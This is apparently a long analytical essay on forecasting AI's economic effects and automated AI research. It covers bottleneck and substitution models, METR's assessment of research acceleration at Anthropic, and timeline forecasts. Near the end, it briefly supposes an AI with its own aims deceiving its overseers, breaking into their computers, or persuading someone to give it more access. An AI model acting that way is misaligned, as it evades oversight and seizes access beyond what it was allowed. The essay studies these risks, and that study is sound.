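Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that people mistake AI being worse at a task for AI not improving at it. He estimates that AI's ability on harder-to-verify tasks is only a couple of years behind and is catching up with its present level in mathematics and coding. He says that tasks vary in how verifiable they are, that the usual training methods still work but take longer when feedback is slow or imperfect, and that some of what models learn on checkable tasks carries over to others.

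OpenAI's figures are good evidence for his view, since the success rate on real research tasks doubled in seven months. METR's ratings of AI-designed evaluations also improved within a year. The rocket experiment shows how a developer might speed up progress by building a simulator for a skill that previously had no training signal. Simulators will be easier to build for rockets and circuits than for deciding which research project to start.

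Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills, though he thinks they are probably still improving fast. There is too little evidence on research taste to tell whether he is right. Fable 5's 60% is one score from one model, and even if a successor scored 70% on the same 92 pairs, much of the difference could be due to chance.

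## Forecasts of economic change when some tasks lag

Forecasters need to know both how far models lag at skills such as choosing research projects or negotiating with suppliers, and how much the economy depends on those skills. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties, researchers still have to establish how a weakness in one faculty affects practical work. Economists usually start with the whole economy instead and ask how much total output rises when some tasks become very cheap and the rest don't.

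### Why the slow part sets the pace

Suppose that a job takes 100 hours, and AI learns to do 90 hours' worth of it 100 times faster. That part now takes 0.9 hours, but the other 10 hours haven't changed, so the whole job takes 10.9 hours. It goes about 9 times faster, not 100. In general:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on tasks that AI has sped up, and s is how many times faster those tasks have become. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law.

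| Share of the job AI speeds up (p) | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Making AI better at the tasks it already does soon adds little. In the middle row, doing those tasks 1,000 times faster instead of 100 times faster adds less than 1 to the overall speed-up. Extending AI to the remaining tasks helps more. Speeding up 99% of the job tenfold saves as much time as speeding up 90% of it a hundredfold.

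The slow tasks also come to take up most of the time. In the example, the last tenth of the job takes 92% of it, so people who are good at that part become more valuable, as does any machine that could do it.

### Whether tasks can replace one another

The bottleneck formula assumes that the job always needs the same amount of every task. In practice people use more of whatever has become cheap, as when a firm replaces some business trips with video calls. Growth models allow for this with a constant-elasticity equation:

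Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i, and αᵢ is how important that task is. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily people switch between tasks. If one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, people use roughly 10σ% more of it relative to the other. When σ is 0, they use tasks in fixed proportions, like wheels and car bodies. A task that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of total spending if σ is below 1 and a larger share if σ is above 1.

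If workers can move freely between tasks, the equation gives:

speed-up = ((1 − p) + p s^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

This formula is the bottleneck formula when σ is 0, and it approaches s^p as σ approaches 1. The table applies it to a job where AI speeds up 90% of the work.

| σ | Speed-up at 100 times faster | Speed-up with no limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 17 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 100 |
| 1 | 63 | No limit |
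| 2 | 90 | No limit |

If σ is below 1, even an AI that is infinitely good at some tasks raises output by only a finite amount, because people still need some of what it can't do. If σ is 1 or higher, being infinitely good at one task is enough to make output infinite, which is a good reason to doubt that σ is that high for the whole economy.

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set σ at 0.3. Most studies put the elasticity that measures how easily machines replace workers between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti treat that elasticity as an upper limit on σ. They also note that the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. One would expect such a fall if σ were below 1.

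These estimates describe machines that each did only a few tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, questions whether estimates fitted to the last 40 years will hold for AI. An AI that could do most of what an office worker does might replace workers more easily than a spreadsheet did.

### What the growth models predict

Jones and Tonetti first consider an extreme case. Machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share p of GDP, and the output of all other tasks stays the same. GDP then rises by a factor of:

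(1 / (1 − p))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of GDP, so infinitely good software would raise GDP by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. They assume that cognitive work is a third of GDP, which is half of what the economy pays to labour. Infinitely good cognitive work would then raise GDP by about 19% at the same σ (they report 18%). The gain would be 50% if σ were 0.5, and GDP would more than triple if σ were 0.75. A modest disagreement about σ therefore changes the forecast more than a very large disagreement about how good AI will become at the tasks it can already do.

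The 19% estimate is also based on the assumption that the displaced office workers produce nothing elsewhere. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, with no extra machinery, the same equation would give a gain of 48%. That is too optimistic, since an accountant can't rewire a house without training. Still, much of the benefit of automation evidently depends on what work the displaced workers do next.

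In their full model, machines gradually take over more tasks, and some of the extra output pays for research that improves the machines further. Jones and Tonetti run it at two speeds:

| | Machines improve as in business generally | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement, relative to workers | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
| Growth in income per person | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
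| Income per person in 2060 | 13% higher than without the acceleration | Infinite, unless some essential tasks always need people |

No economy can have infinite income, so the last cell means growth too fast for the model to describe. Even in that case, explosive growth begins only after machines take over the last essential tasks.

Jones and Tonetti also vary the long-run outcome in the slower version. In one case people must always do 3% of tasks, and in another machines eventually do everything. Growth looks the same in both cases for the next 75 years. If the slower version is right, economists could watch GDP for decades without learning whether the last few tasks can be automated.

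The weakest input to Jones and Tonetti's analysis is the record of past automation. They asked ChatGPT to list tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken them over in each period. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines have improved than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Coey's main objection is that the model spreads new ideas across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. This is a strong point, because companies would have good reason to automate a task that takes 92% of the remaining time. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model where machines learn from data. If tasks can't easily replace one another, investment flows to those with little data, and automation keeps spreading. If they can,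 investment may pile into tasks that already have plenty of data, and automation may stall at a small set of them. A low σ therefore limits the gains from partial automation but also makes investment in the lagging tasks more likely. That investment may not be enough if a task gives slow feedback or needs a kind of robot that nobody knows how to build.

Others expect much faster growth. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), by Bayesian Investor, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, provided automation spreads quickly enough.

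The economists' position would gain support if AI became far cheaper and more capable while its share of national income stayed flat and wages rose in the jobs it couldn't do. A rising share would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that σ is higher than the economists think, or only that firms are using AI for more tasks. To tell these apart, researchers would have to track spending on a fixed set of tasks that AI already does.

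### Work that depends on the lagging skills

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. These tasks resist automation for different reasons. Rewiring requires hands and eyes that work in cramped, unfamiliar spaces. Negotiating requires social modelling. Professional sport would still need people even if robots played better, because spectators want to watch people.

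In many jobs, AI can do some tasks but lags on others. Management and nursing, for example, both combine paperwork that AI can increasingly do with long hours of dealing with people. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, cites an estimate that people could do about 35% of the tasks in the US economy remotely. If those tasks took 35% of working time and AI did them instantly, the bottleneck formula would give a speed-up of 1/0.65, or about 1.5 times.

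Physical work could remain a bottleneck even if machines could do it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) separates two cases. If computing power is limited, people may keep a job because automating it costs too much. If computing power grows without limit, they keep it only if some essential physical task is impossible to automate. The first case seems much more likely for electricians and nurses, whose jobs could be automated once robots become cheap enough.

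AI's effect on a job also depends on how employers reorganise the work. Suppose a purchasing officer spends 60% of her time on research and drafting and 40% negotiating with suppliers. If AI does the first part 100 times faster, she can handle about 2.5 times as many contracts. Her company might then buy standard parts through online auctions run by AI and keep her for the difficult deals. If that moves half of her negotiating time to the AI, she can handle about 4.8 times as many contracts as she did originally, because the company needs less negotiation, even though the AI has become no better at it.

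The speedup alone doesn't determine how many purchasing officers the company needs. At 2.5 times the speed, the same number of contracts takes about 40% of the staff, but if contracts become so cheap to arrange that the company signs three times as many, it has to hire more people. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) makes the same distinction between tasks and jobs, and cites economic research in which automation also creates new tasks for people.

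Reorganising can be slow and unpleasant. Ho gives the example of email. Language models write good emails, but to answer all of someone's email, an AI would have to know what they had said in meetings, which might mean recording much of their day. It would also need to know which job offers would tempt them and whom they were trying to avoid.

### Forecasts from a single trend

Many forecasts of transformative AI skip these steps and extend one measure of capability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extrapolated METR's time horizons and concluded that, within three to six years, AI might automate many cognitive tasks that take experts up to a month. The trend has since become steeper. If the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month of 167 hours around September 2027. In *AI is dramatically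 accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) describes a "naive extrapolation" in which AI keeps speeding up its own development and reaches superintelligence within a year.

Extrapolating the trend deserves some credit, because people who trusted it have mostly forecast better than people who expected it to stop. But the starting point is uncertain. METR (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 between 1 hour 49 minutes and 20 hours 25 minutes, a range that covers about a year of progress at the current pace.

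A larger problem is that the result depends on which skill the forecaster extrapolates from. Ho cites Tamay Besiroglu's rough calculation that chess programs of the early 1990s already had time horizons of hours or days. Anyone who had judged AI by chess would have expected most office work to disappear before the web arrived.

Employers may also need much more than a 50% success rate. If success falls with task length at the rate METR usually finds, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 8 minutes. METR says it can't measure such high success rates accurately, but it expects the horizons at those rates to follow a similar trend. It also says an 8-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score.

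Forecasts that extrapolate from a single measure would gain support if a model that can complete month-long software projects could soon do the same in fields such as purchasing or hospital management, without special training for each. If the model needed years of separate development for each field, the measure would have tracked little besides progress in software.

### What experts thought was missing

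For *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, published in October 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked experts what obstacles remain before AI can automate most cognitive work. The report draws mainly on people who think scaling up language models will be enough. They had little reason to exaggerate the obstacles, so their list is a useful check on the trend lines.

The experts mentioned tasks that are hard to verify, tasks that take people a long time, and messy settings where a worker has to deal with others and set priorities. AISI's example of a messy setting is a vending machine business that Anthropic had Claude run, which failed to make a profit. The experts also described models as unreliable, poor at learning on the job and short of original insight. Unreliability is a bigger problem on long tasks because small errors add up. A worker who gets each step right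 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

Some of this is out of date. At the time, people had the advantage on tasks longer than a few hours, and AISI extrapolated that models would be able to do month-long tasks in 2030. Most of the experts also considered the lack of original scientific insight a major shortcoming, but models have since proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for generations. For the hard-to-verify tasks, AISI proposed that one sign of progress would be an official win in a competition that no program can mark, such as an essay prize.

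*Understanding AI Trajectories*, the full report by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, attributes much of the progress up to September 2025 to greater computing power and leaves open how much of the remaining progress will need new research ideas. Learning on the job may matter most for an economic forecast, because a company would need to reorganise far less around a model that could pick up the company's habits as a new employee does.

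### Organisations as the limit

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast that transformation happens. They announce STABL, a research organisation that will study what keeps AI from having larger effects. The essay builds on *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet.

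Kapoor and colleagues disagree with those who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle, and with those who treat existing institutions as fixed. They use the example of medicine, where AI may find new drugs much faster but clinical trials still take years. Suppose a drug needs 4 years of discovery and 8 years of trials. Instant discovery makes the process only 1.5 times faster, while also halving the length of the trials makes it 3 times faster. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want researchers to ask how regulators could test drugs more quickly, instead of stopping once they have identified the bottleneck.

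Economic history supports the forecasts of gradual change. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, computers and other new technologies spread. The economist Timothy Taylor adds, in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) on the blog Conversable Economist, that AI can't create more land or natural resources, and that political change can also be a bottleneck.

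Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They had agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is good evidence of a gap, but only repeated tests can establish that it is growing, and OpenAI's success rate on its researchers' real tasks doubled in seven months. A gap measured in hours would also widen if AI improved at the same rate on both kinds of task, even though the delay between them stayed the same.

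The claim about organisations is easier to test. If firms that redesign their work around AI far outperform firms that buy the same models and change nothing, and a better model doesn't close the gap, then organisation is the limit. If each new model raises output almost everywhere within months, organisation isn't the limit. The test for the chasm is whether reviewers keep rejecting the agents' papers as the agents' scores on checkable tasks rise.

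### The same curve a few years later

Others accept that skills are uneven but think this only delays the economic effects. Thomas Kwa of METR, replying to Ho's article, predicted that economically valuable tasks would be harder for AI than benchmarks by a constant factor, but that AI would improve at similar rates on both. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI and human work, gives some support to this view, because several human advantages documented in 2023 and 2024 had narrowed or disappeared by the time it was written. The review also notes that general-purpose technologies have historically taken decades to spread, so AI's weaker skills could catch up well before the technology has spread through the economy.

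If this view is right, the economic effects would arrive late and then suddenly. If AI works 100 times faster than people, extending it from 90% to 95% of a job raises the overall speed-up from about 9 times to 17 times, while extending it from 99% to 100% raises the speed-up from about 50 times to 100 times. Slow growth today is therefore compatible with both a permanent bottleneck and one that will disappear in a few years.

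Delays between domains are therefore more informative than GDP. But in 2025, METR had data on too few lagging domains to tell whether they would catch up or stagnate. It also pointed out that the date of full automation depends on the last skills AI acquires, which may be skills nobody has measured.

A new measurement of computer use would be a cheap way to test whether lagging tasks follow the same curve with a delay or fall further behind. If the 2025 trend has continued, the horizon for computer use should now be about an hour. A result near an hour would support a delay, while a result of 5 minutes would support a growing gap. Physical and social work need similar measurements, repeated every few months on the same tasks, but these would be much more expensive.

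## Forecasts that depend on automated AI research

A model that negotiates badly can't run a purchasing department, but it might build a successor that can if it is good enough at AI research. Some forecasters therefore give little weight to the gaps in current models' skills. This is Bostrom's idea of indirect reach, applied to AI research, which AI companies are already trying to automate. If models can build such successors, the slow tasks in the bottleneck formula will soon become faster.

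### From research skill to missing skills

The argument has four steps:

- AI becomes good at the work that AI researchers do.
- AI companies therefore get much more research done.
- The extra research makes models improve faster.
- The improvements include skills the models lacked, such as negotiating.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides researchers' work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and leave out how well a model generates and prioritises ideas. Once AI can do the whole job, a company with enough computing power could run many copies of an automated researcher day and night.

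Automated researchers could give a model a skill it lacks in two ways. They might find a better learning method that lets the model learn many missing skills, such as negotiation, from a few examples each. Otherwise, they would have to write practice tasks and build simulators for each skill separately, and social skills would still need slow practice with real people.

Recent evidence from AI companies is relevant to the first three steps, but there is very little on the fourth because the companies measure progress mainly with well-specified tasks.

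### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

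The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

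A jump caused by a single unusually large model could also look like an acceleration. In July, the podcast host Rob Wiblin argued in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that this might explain the rise in scores when Anthropic introduced Mythos, because progress seemed to return to its old rate over the next two months. Later data count against this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a one-off jump, but the newer internal models are not.

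METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used for training. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

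METR has some independence from Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

METR's access also revealed a difference between what Anthropic had published and what it believed. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. One of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in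 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. Suppose the two used to contribute equally to progress. If total progress doubles while computing power grows at its old rate, the methods have to improve (2 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 3 times as fast.

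Better methods in turn require both labour and experiments. A simple assumption is:

research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling output with the same computing power requires nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she estimates that about ten times as much would be needed today, though this is very uncertain. That is equivalent to giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day.

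The answer depends heavily on METR's estimate. On the same assumptions, an overall speed-up of 1.3 would require 2.6 times the labour, and a speed-up of 3 would require 25 times.

More direct evidence on researchers' productivity is weak. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold, close to Cotra's figure, but in May METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that such questions are hard to answer accurately. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculates that, if the code was as good as before, this increase would imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output.

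In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. Either researchers' productivity has risen very quickly since then, or some part of the reasoning from METR's estimate to Cotra's is wrong.

### Whether the loop speeds up

Automated research could make very capable AI arrive sooner without causing an explosion in which each improvement makes the next one come faster. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates these possibilities by tracing how capability affects research labour, how labour affects total research effort, and how effort in turn affects capability.

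A toy model shows how the links combine. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, L the amount of research labour and E all the research effort so far. Computing power stays fixed, and:

L = S^a, yearly effort = L^b and S = E^r

The growth rate of S is then proportional to E^(abr − 1). Progress keeps accelerating if abr is more than 1, but slows down if it is less than 1, even though AI is doing all the research. With a = 2, b = 0.5 and r = 1.2, abr is 1.2, and each doubling of E makes growth 15% faster. If a shortage of computing power cuts b to 0.3, abr falls to 0.72, and each doubling of E makes growth 18% slower.

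Davidson thinks the METR assessment shows that the link from capability to labour (a) is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in the index brought a large rise in useful labour. He also raises his estimate of the link from labour to effort (b). Progress roughly doubled, although some economists had expected a shortage of computing power to cancel out most of the benefit of extra labour. A shortage could still hold research back later, and some methods may only work, or only be discoverable, in larger training runs.

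He only slightly changed his view of r, the link from effort to capability. Some recent progress came from research becoming more productive, as it did when reinforcement learning took off. Epoch AI similarly found that an earlier acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, at a time when AI could not yet do much research.

Davidson considers an explosion more likely than he did before, but says it could go either way. Even without one, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster. His loop does not address breadth, because its output is a score on a capability index, which could rise explosively without the models getting any better at, for example, calming an angry customer.

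### Dates from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses this kind of evidence to forecast dates. Its original model extrapolated METR's time horizons to predict when an automated coder would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

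Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. They subtract one from the speed-up and estimate how fast the result doubles. For example, if engineers now work three times as fast with AI, the result is two. After one doubling it is four, which means engineers work five times as fast.

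METR's assessment then changed the forecasts greatly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about what attributing 80% of METR's 1.9-fold speed-up to AI would give. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% in their most aggressive forecast.

They now forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The table shows the forecast from each of their methods.

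| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate skill at choosing research ideas | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate staff's own estimates of how much AI helps | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much each point on the capability index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the existing model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

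The last date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on the same sources, Anthropic's internal data and METR's reading of it. If the 1.7 figure is wrong, several of the dates are too. Lifland and colleagues also say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

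The forecast for broad ability is less certain. The group gives a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work. In many of its scenarios, then, models gain the missing skills within months of becoming superhuman researchers. METR's data do not directly measure this move from research skill to broad ability.

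The group's forecasting record is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted, and they later raised the estimate to 75%. But the 1.7 figure is about five months ahead of *AI 2027*'s schedule.

### Computing power, judgement and checkable tasks

Wiblin's main reason for doubt is that even if a company could automate its whole staff, it would still have a limited number of chips for experiments and training. Problems also get harder as researchers solve the easy ones. One researcher told Wiblin that work that took a year during a PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, but that better tools had only kept progress roughly steady.

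METR's results weaken this objection but don't remove it. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. If computing power becomes the limit, we would expect researchers to report ever larger speed-ups from AI while the index stops accelerating.

Poor research judgement could be a harder limit to overcome, as even Fable 5 was barely better than guessing at picking the research proposals that experts preferred. Wiblin describes an Anthropic test in which Mythos suggested a better direction in 64% of cases where the company's researchers thought they had chosen badly, but in only 20% of cases where they thought they had chosen well. AI models judged which direction was better in both sets. A model like this could help researchers correct mistakes, but a company that replaced its researchers with it would also lose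 their good decisions.

METR likewise found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". In March, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026, and named judgement and creativity as the skills that still lagged.

The gains might also be limited to domains where results are easy to check. Test scores show whether a change to a training method improved a model, so automated researchers would find it easiest to improve skills that can be tested. Chan and colleagues argue that safety research may speed up less than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure. Progress in negotiation would probably also speed up less, for the same reason.

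The businesses AI models have tried to run suggest how far behind the messier skills are. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm where an AI hired two baristas and dealt with Swedish bureaucracy, but sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The balance of a shop in San Francisco fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in three months. Many cafés run by people also fail, so these losses don't prove much on their own. But if faster research is producing broad skills, businesses like these should start to make money as the index rises. If the index rises and they keep losing money, the gains are staying in checkable domains.

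Naam wants Anthropic to publish its models' success rates on its staff's tasks, as OpenAI does. This would be an easy way to find out whether Anthropic's faster progress extends to real work.

### Which abilities arrive first

Even if automated research eventually produces every skill, the order matters because people will have to deal with the effects of the early skills before the later ones exist. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares three paths in *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025). In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough leads rapidly to superintelligence. In a "turbocharged economy", AI transforms many industries first. In "epistemics first", AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate.

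Suppose that by 2028 AI designs drugs, chips and weapons better than any team of engineers, but its social skills, such as negotiation, are no better than those of today's models until 2032. Physical products would give some warning, because companies have to build factories and run trials. People would still do most of the persuading and managing, so they would have time to learn from early mistakes, as in the turbocharged economy. But if AI is best at designing other AI, there may be no such warning, and the outcome could be closer to the silent explosion.

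If AI becomes good at engineering before it becomes good at social reasoning, the main danger is what people do with the resulting inventions. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that forecasts when and how attackers might use weapons of mass destruction. Defenders have an advantage if it arrives before AI that helps to build such weapons. But forecasting what attackers will do depends partly on social modelling, so the AI that helps to build weapons would tend to arrive first. An AI with aims of its own but weak social skills would have trouble deceiving its overseers, though it might not need to if it could break into their computers.

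In the reverse scenario, AI persuades and negotiates better than any person by 2028, but its engineering is no better than today's until 2032. This AI could spread through existing apps in weeks. The harm would be hard to see because conversations are private and people who have been manipulated rarely report it. The likely dangers are fraud, propaganda and a great deal of influence for whoever controls the best system. An AI with its own aims might also persuade someone to give it more access.

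This order would leave four years before the new weapons arrived, during which good AI mediators might help governments agree on how to control them. But the extra time would help much less if people had come to rely on advisers that misled them. Forethought similarly argues that using AI in decision-making early could make the world much better or much worse at handling what follows.

Automated research would also change the length of the warning. A gap that would take four years to close at the old pace would close in two if automated research doubled the pace in both domains. If it doubled the pace of technology design alone, people would still have four years before AI gained the social skill, but they would have to absorb eight years' worth of new technology in that time.

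For the silent explosion path, Forethought suggests preparing to automate safety research and perhaps to slow down together. For a turbocharged economy, it suggests legal frameworks for AI agents and ways to stop power from concentrating. For epistemics first, it suggests learning to measure which AI advisers people can trust. It adds that funders can partly choose the order by speeding up the technologies they want early.

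Forethought thinks the silent path gets too much attention, because technology rarely advances in one large jump and existing systems already seem almost able to change a lot. The past year gives some support to both sides. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled on internal models that the public couldn't see, the kind of acceleration that Forethought's critics worry about. But the company's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion by May, according to Wiblin, so AI's economic effects are no longer so modest.

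### How recent forecasts have fared

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for AI's time horizon on software tasks at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and by March she thought the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

Her main mistake was trusting the long-run trend. Starting from five hours, doubling every seven months gives about 16 hours after a year, while doubling every 3.5 months, as in 2025, gives 54. She concluded that she should have used the latest year's growth rate to forecast the next year. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median, but it comes from newer and harder tasks, so it doesn't establish which forecast was better.

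She also made ten forecasts about particular tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of the easier tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the harder ones. She reported the results as of 13 August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). AI models helped her a lot with the scoring.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Result | Harder task (20%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
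| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Organising events | Arrange a child's birthday party | Unclear | Arrange a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a poor but sellable visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
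| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

Her probabilities implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. With more than four months left, it had completed two or three of the easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones. She judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

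AI progress was clearly ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, a bit ahead in games, and only roughly on track in organising events, which involves dealing with guests and suppliers. This is roughly what we would expect if AI were improving fastest at skills whose results can be checked. But ten tasks are too few to establish a pattern, and she chose them partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make tasks easier for AI.
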